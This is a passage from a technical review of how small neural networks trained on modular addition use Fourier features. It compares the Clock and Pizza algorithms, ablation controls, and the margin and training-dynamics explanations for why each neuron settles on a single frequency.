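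Before comparing the languages, they had to establish that the networks used Fourier components. They recorded the MLP activations for all pairs, took the two-dimensional DFT, and picked the five frequencies with the most power in waves of a + b (or a − b for subtraction). One intervention kept only the average activation and these five frequencies, while the other removed the five and kept the rest.

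The last column below comes from a separate test in the same study, which removed a random eight-dimensional subspace from the final residual stream. For networks with two tasks, the table shows the results on addition.

| Training tasks | Accuracy with only the five frequencies | Drop in accuracy without them | Drop without a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.001 |
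| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.002 |
| Addition and subtraction | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Addition and maximum | 0.941 | 0.987 | 0.234 |

Riemenschneider and Frank conclude that the five frequencies are both sufficient and necessary. This is convincing for addition alone, since keeping only those frequencies preserved every answer and removing them took all 20 networks from perfect accuracy to the level of guessing. Their test also improves on the original in one respect, because they edit the MLP activations rather than the finished logits.

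The result is less clear for networks that also learned to find the larger of two numbers. Their average accuracy with five frequencies was 0.941, with a standard deviation of 0.097 across networks, so some of them probably rely on more than five. Riemenschneider and Frank also kept only networks with at least 98% accuracy on unseen pairs, and had to train 72 to get 20.

### What Fourier ablation can miss

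Removing a frequency from a layer produces activations that no real input would produce, and these may have unforeseen effects in later layers. The problem is small after the MLP, where only linear maps follow and the logits lose exactly what the removed wave contributed. It would be larger at the embedding, which is followed by the attention softmax and ReLU. Nanda and colleagues ablated frequencies at the MLP and the logits, so their evidence that the peaks in the embedding contribute to the later waves comes mostly from weights and fits.

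Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, examined that stretch of the same network with artificial inputs. They replaced the embedding of each number with its component at one key frequency, which is a point on an ellipse in a plane, and moved the point continuously. In suitable coordinates, the Clock algorithm multiplies two complex numbers. If one of them stays fixed, moving the other around a small circle should move the product around a small circle too. In the trained network, the small circles became ellipses that were typically 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as they were wide. The direction of travel reversed at 1% of the points tested for frequency 14 and at 21% for frequency 42.

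The network carries out the Clock algorithm on the 113 inputs it has seen, but only approximates it for inputs in between. This does not seem to affect its answers. At epoch 9,400, the distortion for a pair of numbers had almost no correlation with the correct answer's lead in the logits. The finding matters more for an analyst who moves an activation partway around a circle and expects the answer to change smoothly.

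Fuentes and colleagues also set a useful example by comparing the five key planes with 20 random planes of matching scale as controls. The key planes had less distortion than 17 of the random planes, but the other three fell within the same range. A comparison with only one of those three could have suggested that the key frequencies were not special.

Nanda and colleagues report no control of this kind for the ten output directions, such as removing ten random directions from the 512-dimensional space of neurons and measuring the loss. The control would probably have shown little effect here, since Riemenschneider and Frank found that removing eight random directions from the 128-dimensional residual stream lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points in networks trained only on addition. Skipping it elsewhere would still be unwise, because in the networks that also learned the maximum,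 the same random removal lowered accuracy by 23 points on average. Without the control, an analyst could have attributed such a drop to whatever structure the ablation was meant to test.

A Fourier ablation also tests only the directions found by Fourier analysis. Little else affects the logits in the modulo 113 network, but other directions can matter more in pretrained language models. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) compared the Fourier directions for numbers with a subspace chosen for its causal effect on the answer. The part of that subspace closest to the Fourier directions accounted for most of the effect in Llama 3.1-8B, but less than half in Gemma 4-12B.

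## Telling apart algorithms that share a spectrum

The Clock algorithm adds angles by multiplying waves in a by waves in b. A network can also add angles by averaging two points on a circle, and its embedding then has the same kind of spectral peaks. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with fixed attention that weighted both numbers equally. In both embeddings, the first four principal components were almost pure waves, with about 99.8% of their power at a single frequency, so the spectra gave no sign that the two networks worked differently.

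### The Pizza algorithm

Let $w = 2\pi k/p$ for modulus p, and place a and b on a circle at the angles wa and wb. The midpoint between them has the coordinates

$$\frac{\cos wa+\cos wb}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},$$

$$\frac{\sin wa+\sin wb}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}.$$

It therefore lies on the line through the centre at half the summed angle, at a distance of |cos(w(a−b)/2)| from the centre. On an ordinary clock face, with p = 12 and k = 1, some midpoints are:

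| Pair | Sum modulo 12 | Distance from centre | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 5 | 0.97 | 75° |
| 1, 4 | 5 | 0.71 | 75° |
| 0, 5 | 5 | 0.26 | 75° |
| 11, 6 | 5 | 0.26 | 255° |
| 1, 7 | 8 | 0 | None |
| 2, 8 | 10 | 0 | None |

Pairs that add up to 5 lie on the same line through the centre but can be on either side of it, which is why Zhong and colleagues compare the regions for each answer to two opposite slices of a pizza. Doubling the angle gives 150°, the angle for 5, on both sides. Twice 75° is 150°, and twice 255° is 510°, which is a full turn plus 150°.

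A network can double the angle with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, which explains 99% of its variance. If the midpoint is (x, y), then |x| − |y| is approximately |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos w(a+b). Turning the axes by 45° gives the matching sine, and ReLU supplies the absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Comparing the result with each possible answer c, as the Clock does, gives the logits

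$$Q_{abc} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The Clock's logits lack the first factor. In a Pizza network, the correct answer's lead shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle, and it vanishes when they are exactly opposite, as 1 and 7 are modulo 12. With a prime modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but modulo 59 the factor still falls to 0.027 for the worst pairs. Using several frequencies mostly solves this problem, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

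When Zhong and colleagues reduced the embedding to a single circle, the fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b and to 32.8% overall. With three circles, it rose to 91.4%. The ordinary network's accuracy on one circle did not depend on a − b, and it reached 100% with three circles. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's single-circle logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

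### Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance

To classify many networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two measures. Gradient symmetricity is the cosine similarity between the gradients of a logit with respect to the two embeddings, averaged over triples (a, b, c):

$$s_g = \operatorname{mean}_{a,b,c}\ \operatorname{sim}\!\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\ \frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right).$$

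In a Pizza network, the logits depend only on the sum $E_a + E_b$, so the gradients with respect to $E_a$ and $E_b$ are equal and $s_g$ is 1. In a Clock with one frequency, the similarity between these gradients is $\cos(w(a - b))$, which averages to 0 over all pairs.

Distance irrelevance uses only the logit of the correct answer, L(a, b). It divides the average spread among pairs with the same difference by the spread among all pairs:

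$$q = \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{d}\operatorname{std}\{L(a,b) : a-b=d\}}{\operatorname{std}\{L(a,b)\}}.$$

If a − b determines the correct logit, q is 0.

| Measure | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The value of 0.99 is weak evidence of what the fixed-attention network learned, because fixed attention adds the two numbers' contributions with equal weight, so the gradients will be almost equal whatever the later layers do with the sum. Distance irrelevance, q, is undefined (0/0) for an exact Clock, where the correct logit is the same for every pair, so a measured value of 0.85 reflects the network's small imperfections. An analyst should also report the spread of the correct logit relative to its average size, since a low q can come from a dependence on a − b that is too small to matter.

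Zhong and colleagues mixed fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions. Networks with mostly fixed attention scored as Pizzas and those with mostly ordinary attention as Clocks, with a sharp transition in between. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to become Clocks. Some networks may be hybrids that treat different circles differently.

These results cover only networks with clearly circular embeddings, which were 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. In the others, plots of the principal components showed lines or looping curves. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* uses a DFT of each component to trace these shapes to plotting components with different frequencies against each other. Such a plot will not show a circle, even if the embedding contains a circle at each frequency.

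### Numerical integration over phases

The two-term formula |x| − |y| shows that absolute values can double an angle, but trained networks use many neurons for this. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how those neurons combine. They studied the fixed-attention network modulo 59, which has 512 neurons. (Their description of Zhong and colleagues' attention setting has the labels reversed, with 0 for ordinary attention and 1 for fixed.)

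In their main example, nearly every neuron has one dominant frequency, the same in its input and output weights. Each neuron also has an input phase $\varphi_i$, which sets the direction in which it measures the midpoint. Its output phase is almost exactly $2\varphi_i$. Leaving out the factor that depends on a − b, the neurons at one frequency contribute

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi_i\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\varphi_i)$$

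to the logit for c, where $\lambda_i$ is the neuron's overall weight. Yip and colleagues interpret each term as a rectangle under a curve, with width $\lambda_i$, so that the sum approximates an integral over all phases. Substituting θ = φ + w(a+b)/2 turns the integral into

$$\cos w(a+b-c)\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\theta\cos 2\theta\,d\theta = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The limits are ±π/2 because ReLU removes the half of the circle where cos θ is negative. The sin 2θ term integrates to zero by symmetry. If the midpoint is on the other side of the centre, ReLU keeps the opposite half and the integral has the same value, so both pizza slices give the same answer.

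The sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5% at the four key frequencies. Yip and colleagues also derived upper bounds on this error from the weights, without running the network on every pair, and these ranged from 48% to 70%. A bound below 100% shows that the interpretation captures something about the weights, but the bounds are so far above the true error that part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

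The spacing of the phases is probably part of what the derived limits leave out. Yip and colleagues call the phases roughly uniform, but at one frequency the gaps between them average 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049. The gaps between randomly placed phases would also have a standard deviation about equal to their average. With equal weights, however, that many random phases would typically give an error of around 25%. Training must therefore have arranged the phases and weights so that most of the errors cancel, which the derived limits do not account for.

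The account fits most networks but not all. Of 151 networks trained from different seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. Among those 100, the relevant errors were below 10% for 82% of network-frequency pairs.

### How a Pizza network can have Clock logits

For the full logits of their main network, Yip and colleagues found that the Clock formula fitted better than the Pizza formula, explaining 98% of the variance compared with 86%. They attribute this to weaker waves at twice each key frequency. Expanding the Pizza's extra factor shows why these waves have such a large effect. With x = w(a − b),

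$$\left|\cos\frac{x}{2}\right| = \frac{2}{\pi}+\frac{4}{3\pi}\cos x-\frac{4}{15\pi}\cos 2x+\cdots$$

The constant 2/π on its own gives Clock logits, so the Clock formula explains 81% of the variance even in an exact Pizza. Most of the rest comes from the next term, which contributes a multiple of

$$\cos w(a-b)\,\cos w(a+b-c) = \tfrac12\left[\cos(2wa-wc)+\cos(2wb-wc)\right].$$

The right-hand side contains only waves in a alone and b alone, at frequency 2k. A network can subtract these waves without multiplying anything, by also embedding the numbers at frequency 2k and passing those waves through the linear part of ReLU, x/2. In about 84% of neurons across seeds, the second-strongest frequency was twice the main one, and its phase gave its contribution the sign needed for this subtraction.

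The first and third rows below follow from the expansion, and the other two are Yip and colleagues' measurements.

| Logits | Variance explained by Clock formula | By Pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Pizza | 81% | 100% |
| Measured, absolute-value half of ReLU only | 85% | 99% |
| Exact Pizza with the cos x term cancelled | 99% | 82% |
| Measured, all logits | 98% | 86% |

The close match supports the explanation. It also means that a good fit of the Clock formula to the logits, such as the 95% fit in the modulo 113 network, does not rule out that the network averages points on a circle.

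Zhong and colleagues had already noticed the doubled frequencies as extra circles in the embedding. Their three main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 15, and the extra ones had 25, 6 and 29. Doubling 17 and 15 gives 34 and 30, which modulo 59 are the same waves as 25 and 29 turning backwards. They concluded that the extra circles hardly affect the predictions, because the main ones alone reach 99.7% accuracy. However, the 91.4% they report elsewhere for three circles suggests a larger role, as do Yip and colleagues' fits. In either case, six peaks in an embedding need not mean six separate contributions to the answer, so an analyst who finds one frequency double another should check whether one corrects the other.

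### Approximate cosets

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that all these networks follow one abstract algorithm. The idea comes from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which remainders modulo numbers without common factors determine the remainder modulo their product. For example, 5 + 4 is 3 modulo 6. The sum leaves remainder 0 when divided by 3, so the answer is in the coset {0, 3}. It leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2, so the answer is also in the coset {1, 3, 5}, and the only number in both cosets is 3.

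A wave of frequency 2 over the numbers modulo 6 has the same value at 0 and 3, so a neuron with this frequency responds to whole cosets such as {0, 3}. With a prime modulus there are no such cosets, but a wave is still positive on a set of numbers that are close together when ordered by the wave's phase. For example, if the answer to an addition modulo 7 is 5, a wave of frequency 1 that peaks at the answer is positive at 4, 5 and 6. For frequency 2, one step along the wave corresponds to adding 4, so a wave that peaks at 5 is positive at 1, 5 and 2. These two sets are approximate cosets, and only the correct answer is in both.

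The network adds the waves, which has nearly the same effect as intersecting the sets:

| Distance from the right answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

This is also the last step of both the Clock and the Pizza, so the coset description fits both algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* compares them to two programs that run the same search with different data structures.

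The theorem that ReLU neurons activate only on approximate cosets adds little to the finding that each neuron has one frequency. By definition, an approximate coset can extend any number of steps in both directions, so the positive part of any single wave qualifies. The claim does exclude networks whose neurons mix many unrelated frequencies.

The paper's predictions about frequencies are more informative. It predicts that the number needed for a clear lead grows with the logarithm of the modulus n, and networks trained on a wide range of moduli followed this pattern closely. For one choice of the required lead and probability of success, the estimate is ln n, or 4.7 for n = 113, where Nanda and colleagues found five key frequencies. Other choices would give other numbers, so the growth rate is better evidence than this match. Among 5,000 networks trained modulo 66, all the architectures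 were also more likely to learn frequencies that give exact cosets, as expected if they were approximating the theorem. However, individual networks often had only one such frequency, alongside others that fit no exact coset.

### Discs and tori

Several of the same researchers went on to compare the shapes of the internal representations. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, start from neurons whose input, before ReLU, is a wave in a plus a wave in b:

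$$\cos(wa+\varphi^L)+\cos(wb+\varphi^R).$$

If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the inputs to all neurons at one frequency depend only on the midpoint, which ranges over a flat disc. If the phases vary independently, the inputs preserve both angles and form a torus, the surface of a ring, in four dimensions. A Clock, where the inputs would already lie on a circle at the summed angle, cannot occur under these assumptions because the starting formula has no products of waves. Evidence against Clocks therefore has to come from trained networks.

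Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues published as examples of the Pizza and Clock algorithms. In both, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs at the frequency shown, and the points formed a disc. They then trained hundreds of networks and counted holes with persistent homology, a method that finds connected pieces, loops and enclosed voids in a cloud of points. A disc has no loops, a circle has one, and a torus has two loops and a void. The first layer usually formed a disc with either type of attention, while a perceptron that received the two embeddings side by side formed a torus.

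That perceptron shows what Zhong and colleagues' measures detect. It has no attention, yet it scores as a Clock on both, with low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance. The reason is that independent phases remove the dependence on a − b. If α and β are the angles at which a neuron's two waves peak and its output weight is cos(wc − α − β), integrating over both angles gives

$$\iint \mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(wa-\alpha)+\cos(wb-\beta)]\cos(wc-\alpha-\beta)\,d\alpha\,d\beta = K\cos w(a+b-c),$$

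with a positive constant K, because shifting α by wa and β by wb moves a and b out of the ReLU. These are exact Clock logits, although ReLU is the only nonlinearity. A high distance irrelevance therefore cannot show that attention multiplies the inputs.

The results of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that networks with fixed and ordinary attention are very close to each other under all metrics. They compare architectures using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that is 0 when the distributions are identical. For the location of each neuron's strongest response, the distance is only 0.03. For gradient symmetricity it is 0.78, which is not close, although the other pairs of architectures are further apart, at 0.97 to 1.35. They also report that some first-layer neurons in networks with ordinary attention contain a wave in a + b,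 so attention does some of the multiplying in those networks.

The neurons' inputs can form a disc even if the gradients for a and b are unequal. The disc describes the inputs for the 59 learned embeddings, whereas a gradient measures the effect of moving an embedding slightly away from its learned position. Such a move can affect attention differently for a than for b.

### One algorithm or two?

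Part of this dispute is about the word "algorithm". All these networks place numbers on a few circles and add up cosines, so they share an algorithm if the word means the overall strategy. They can differ if it means the sequence of operations, because multiplying waves in attention is not the same as averaging points and doubling their angle in the MLP. Zhong and colleagues define the Pizza algorithm by its output pattern rather than its internal circuit, but the cancellation at doubled frequencies can hide that pattern.

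Whether a network multiplies the waves before ReLU or through it is still an open empirical question. To test this, an analyst could take the two-dimensional DFT of the neurons' inputs and remove the product terms at one key frequency at a time. The loss should rise sharply if attention does the multiplying and barely change if the MLP does. A second test would replace each head's attention weights with their averages.

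*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* reports something close to the first test. Replacing every first-layer neuron with a fitted sum of a wave in a and a wave in b left accuracy at 100% for a wide range of training settings, including in transformers with ordinary attention. This suggests that the multiplication happens in the MLP. The loss would be more informative than accuracy, though, because when the correct answer's logit is far above the others, that gap can shrink a lot without causing a mistake.

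The modulo 113 network is the most important one to test, since the Clock account began there. It was also trained on a much smaller share of the pairs than the networks of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, which used 90%, and with much stronger weight decay. Two of its attention heads compute products, at frequencies 35 and 52, so removing the product terms from the neurons' inputs should raise the loss at those two frequencies and have much less effect at 14, 41 and 42. If so, the network multiplies in attention at some frequencies and in the MLP at others, and an analyst would have to classify each frequency separately.

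## What the symmetry of the task forces and what training adds

Multiplying waves and averaging points on circles are different computations, but both use waves over the cycle. Waves suit the mathematical structure of modular addition better than any other basis, so their presence in a trained network may reflect the task more than anything specific to the network.

### Addition as a convolution

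The convolution of two lists f and g over a cycle of length p is

$$(f*g)_t = \sum_{s=0}^{p-1} f_s\, g_{t-s}.$$

Let $\mathbf{1}_a$ be the one-hot list for the number a. In the convolution of $\mathbf{1}_a$ and $\mathbf{1}_b$, the only nonzero term has s = a and t − s = b, so $\mathbf{1}_a * \mathbf{1}_b = \mathbf{1}_{a+b}$. A network that receives one-hot inputs and learns to add modulo p is therefore learning a convolution. The DFT turns convolution into ordinary multiplication at each frequency:

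$$\widehat{(f*g)}_k = \hat f_k\,\hat g_k.$$

The DFT of $\mathbf{1}_a$ at frequency k is $e^{-2\pi i k a/p}$, so multiplying two of these adds the angles, as the Clock algorithm does. Transforming back gives a score for each answer c:

$$\frac{1}{p}\left(1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2} \cos w_k(a+b-c)\right).$$

The target output is 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others. Adding 1 modulo p is a shift, and the p eigenvalues of the shift matrix are all different, so its only eigenvectors are the Fourier waves and their multiples. The Fourier basis is therefore the only one, up to scaling, that separates the problem into independent parts. On this view, the basis follows from the task, so it is unsurprising that a network uses it.

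However, ordinary addition is also a convolution. If the inputs run only from 0 to 56, no sum exceeds 112, and the addition table is one corner of the modulo 113 table. A network trained on that corner could represent each number as a magnitude, a position along a line, and add the magnitudes. Its embedding would have the spectrum of a ramp, with no separate peaks. A fair test of which representation networks learn needs an architecture that can use either magnitudes or circles. If a network only adds the two embeddings and computes the answer from their sum with a linear map, it can use magnitudes but not circles, because adding two points on a circle doesn't add their angles.

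A task being a convolution therefore doesn't by itself make waves the expected solution. The full modular table also has translation symmetry, because replacing a with a + 1 and c with c + 1 leaves the table unchanged, even at the ends. Wrapping around also makes it less convenient to represent numbers by magnitude, since the network would have to subtract 113 for about half of all pairs.

### Four claims about symmetry

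"Symmetry explains the Fourier structure" can mean four things:

1. The waves diagonalise the solution, so a network can handle each frequency separately.
2. Each neuron carries one frequency.
3. The network as a whole uses few frequencies, such as five of 56.
4. It uses these particular frequencies, such as 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The convolution argument supports only the first. Its formula gives all 56 frequencies the same weight, and it doesn't mention neurons.

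A circulant matrix of inner products, also called a Gram matrix, leaves the same questions open. Let E be the matrix with one embedding per row, so that its Gram matrix is $G = EE^T$. Rotating the hidden dimensions replaces E with ER, where $RR^T = I$, and

$$(ER)(ER)^T = E\,RR^T E^T = G.$$

Rotating the hidden dimensions doesn't change the Gram matrix G, so if G is circulant, its eigenvectors are waves under any rotation. But a rotation can mix frequencies freely within each dimension. In the extreme case of one-hot vectors, the Gram matrix is the identity and each coordinate contains every frequency equally. The p × p matrix whose columns are the cosines and sines, scaled to length 1, has the same Gram matrix, but each of its coordinates has a single frequency. Explaining single-frequency neurons therefore requires something that a rotation would change, such as the ReLU, which acts on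 each neuron separately.

### Circulant features without gradient descent

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, obtained circulant structure without a neural network. They used kernel machines, which predict the answer for a new input from its similarity to each training input. An ordinary kernel machine has a fixed measure of similarity. Their method, the Recursive Feature Machine, improves it in rounds:

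1. Fit the kernel machine exactly to the training pairs.
2. Measure which changes to the input affect its output most, by averaging the products of its gradients over the training data.
3. Use the square root of the resulting matrix, M, to measure similarity in the next round.

For addition modulo 61, the training loss was zero in every round, and test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds before rising sharply to 100%. Grokking therefore requires neither a neural network nor gradient descent. The final matrix had the form

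$$M = \begin{pmatrix} A & C^T \\ C & A \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = c_1 I + c_2\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T$ is the matrix of ones and C is circulant. (Mallinar and colleagues also count matrices that are constant along the opposite diagonals as circulant.) For multiplication, the stripes appeared after they reordered the inputs by discrete logarithm.

Block A contains the inner products between values of the same input. All its off-diagonal entries are equal, so it has the same power at all 30 nonconstant frequencies. The task's symmetry explains the equal entries, because relabelling every number n as un + s, with u nonzero, can turn any pair of different numbers into any other pair without changing the task.

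The stripes in block C, which compares a with b, must come from the random choice of training pairs rather than from symmetry. The task stays the same if a shifts by s and b shifts independently by t, as long as c shifts by s + t. If the method were trained on the complete table, it would respect this symmetry, and every entry of C would be the same.

The particular circulant the method finds apparently doesn't matter much. Mallinar and colleagues filled C with a random circulant matrix, transformed the inputs with the result, and trained an ordinary kernel machine on them, which learned addition better than the recursive method did. Neural networks trained on 17.5% of the pairs reached perfect test accuracy within several hundred epochs when given the transformed inputs, while networks with one-hot inputs had not reached it after 3,000. A random circulant has power at every frequency, with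 no small group far above the rest, so generalising does not require a sparse spectrum.

Mallinar and colleagues also proved that a kernel machine with suitable circulant features carries out Fourier multiplication exactly. The proof covers the complete table and uses a different feature matrix for each answer, a shift that already marks which pairs have that answer. The theorem shows that circulant features are compatible with Fourier multiplication, but it can't explain how a model generalises from part of the table.

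Their neural networks also had circulant structure, in $W_1^T W_1$, where $W_1$ is the first layer's weight matrix. This product is a Gram matrix over the inputs. Rotating the neurons leaves it unchanged, so it does not determine how many frequencies each neuron has.

### Why a neuron settles on one frequency

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derived single-frequency neurons for a network with one hidden layer. Each neuron has a weight u(a) for the first number, v(b) for the second and w(c) for each answer, and the logit for c is

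$$\sum_i \left(u_i(a)+v_i(b)\right)^2 w_i(c).$$

The margin is the smallest gap, over all input pairs, between the correct answer's score and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. As the penalty on the weights shrinks towards zero, the best possible network approaches the largest margin achievable for its weight size. The problem is then to find the weights that achieve this margin.

Averaged over all pairs and wrong answers, a neuron's contribution to the lead is proportional to the following sum, where the bar marks a complex conjugate:

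$$\sum_{j=1}^{p-1}\overline{\hat w_j}\;\hat u_j\,\hat v_j.$$

Squaring produces the product u(a)v(b). Averaging its product with w(a + b) leaves only terms in which all three weight lists have the same frequency, which is where the convolution structure enters. Suppose a share $s_j$ of the neuron's squared weights is at frequency j (counting j and −j together). Dividing it equally among u, v and w is best, and that frequency then contributes in proportion to $s_j^{3/2}$. Because the exponent is above 1, it pays to concentrate. Two frequencies with half the power each contribute

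$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^{3/2} \approx 0.71$$

times as much as one frequency with all of it.

By the theorem, in any maximum-margin network with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, every neuron has a single frequency and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. Maximizing the margin requires all the frequencies because the margin depends on the highest-scoring wrong answer, and only the sum of all the cosines gives every wrong answer the same score. Morwani and colleagues also constructed a network that answers every pair correctly without any frequency sparsity in its neurons, but its margin is smaller. Correct answers therefore don't require single-frequency neurons, which result from the preference for a large margin at a given weight size.

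In a test on addition modulo 71, training with the penalty that the theorem assumes put nearly all of each neuron's power at one frequency. In a ReLU network trained with the usual penalty on squared weights, the share was slightly lower, at around 90%.

The theorem uses an unusual penalty, the sum of the cubes of the neurons' weight sizes. Doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies both its contribution to the logits and its penalty by eight, so the total penalty for the same logits is equal whether the network uses a few large neurons or many small ones. Using every frequency therefore doesn't increase the penalty. It might under a different penalty, so the single-frequency result probably generalizes to other networks more easily than the result about using every frequency.

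*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to sums of k numbers, replacing the square with a k-th power. Each neuron again has one frequency, and the network as a whole uses all of them. Concentrating a neuron's power on one frequency becomes more advantageous as k grows, because the exponent becomes (k + 1)/2. With four inputs, a neuron that splits its power equally between two frequencies contributes only 35% as much as one that puts the same power into a single frequency.

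The theorem requires $2^{2k-2}(p-1)$ neurons, four times as many for each additional input, though Li and colleagues note that fewer may be enough. They trained a network with the required 2,944 neurons to add four numbers modulo 47. Nearly all neurons had a single frequency, and they were spread almost evenly over all 23 frequencies. In a one-layer transformer trained on the same kind of task, each dimension of the product of the attention's key and query matrices contained two cosines with different frequencies, so the attention weights did not meet the single-frequency condition.

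### All 11 frequencies modulo 23

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* examines how training reaches such a solution. Its main network has 512 ReLU neurons that receive one-hot inputs directly, and it trains on all pairs modulo 23. Every neuron ended up with one dominant frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies.

Each neuron's output phase was twice its input phase φ, the same relation that Yip and colleagues found in a network with fixed attention. If the activation is a square, a neuron with this relation adds an amount proportional to

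$$\cos^2\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left[\cos w(a+b-c) + 2\cos(wc+2\varphi) + \cos\left(w(a+b+c)+4\varphi\right)\right]$$

to the logit for c. Only the first term in the brackets favours the right answer. The other two are noise, but they depend on φ while the first does not. Neurons with evenly spread phases therefore agree on the first term and cancel each other's noise, which the paper compares to a majority vote. For this activation, three neurons per frequency are enough, with phases of 0°, 120° and 240°.

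The factor in front of the brackets is the square of the Pizza's, and it leaves its own errors. After adding up all the frequencies, the logits are proportional to

$$-1 + \frac p2\,[c=a+b] + \frac p4\,[c=2a] + \frac p4\,[c=2b],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the right answer, 8, scores 10.5. The answers 6 and 10 score 4.75, and all others score −1. The network still answers correctly, because the right answer has the highest score.

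The trained ReLU network works in much the same way. When the researchers replaced ReLU with a square or an absolute value after training, without adjusting any weights, accuracy stayed at 100%. With a linear or cubic function, it fell to about 4%, which is chance. The square and absolute value give x and −x the same output, as the |x| part of ReLU does. The network therefore uses that part to multiply, since it has no attention that could do so instead.

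The frequency of each neuron depends on its random starting weights. At the start, a neuron's weights contain all 11 frequencies. If the weights are small, all answers have nearly equal probabilities, so each neuron's training depends only on its own weights, and its frequencies also grow separately. Let α and β be the sizes of one frequency in the input and output weights, and D the difference between twice the input phase and the output phase. For a square activation, these sizes grow approximately as

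$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = p\,\alpha^2\cos D,$$

while D moves towards 0. A frequency that is already large or well aligned grows faster, which increases its lead. For instance, suppose two frequencies both have D = 0 and one starts 10% smaller. By the time the larger one has grown a hundredfold, it is about 12 times the size of the other. If all frequencies start at the same size, the paper proves that the one with the smallest phase difference very probably wins.

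Weight decay makes the neurons' spectra cleaner. In a run trained on 75% of the pairs, each neuron already had a dominant frequency when the network finished memorising, along with weaker components at other frequencies. Weight decay then removed most of the weaker components. This does not by itself reduce the number of frequencies in the network, since different neurons can keep different ones.

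ReLU also puts some power back into multiples of a neuron's frequency. One neuron started with only frequency 1 and later had small components at frequencies 3 and 5 in its input weights and at 2 and 3 in its output weights. According to the paper's analysis, the r-th multiple is driven about 1/r² as strongly as the main frequency. An analyst should therefore check whether a small peak is a multiple of the main frequency, modulo p, before treating it as a second frequency.

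### Why the transformer uses five

The modulo 113 transformer also has 512 MLP neurons, but it uses only five of its 56 frequencies. The larger modulus does not explain the difference. If each neuron were assigned one of the 56 frequencies independently and at random, each frequency would get about nine neurons on average, and the chance that any frequency was missing would be about 0.6%. Something must be making the transformer's neurons concentrate on the same few frequencies.

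The fit to the training data favours more frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* compared networks built by hand with 128 neurons of equal size, varying only the number of frequencies modulo 23:

| Frequencies | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 11 | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Attention seems unnecessary for a sparse spectrum. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports few frequencies and low-rank weights in recurrent networks. Abbott and Machta, in *Sparse spectra in learned representations of symmetries*, call the small number of frequencies curious and report that much simpler networks also use few frequencies. The perceptrons that Manir and Rupa trained also had fairly sparse embeddings.

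Like the transformer, those perceptrons have a learned embedding, which the network modulo 23 lacks. Every neuron receives the numbers through the embedding, so strengthening a wave there makes it easier for all of them to use. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) tracked the frequencies in a 128-dimensional embedding during training with strong weight decay. A few persisted, and the rest quickly fell to almost zero. Lack of space can't explain this in the modulo 113 network, because 56 cosine and sine pairs need only 112 of the embedding's 128 dimensions.

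An embedding also changes which solution weight decay favours. Suppose a wave passes through L weight matrices, with strengths $s_1, \dots, s_L$, and ends up in the logits with coefficient $s_1 s_2\cdots s_L = c$. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared strengths. For a given c, the smallest possible penalty has equal strengths and is $L\,c^{2/L}$. If m frequencies share a total coefficient C equally, the penalty is

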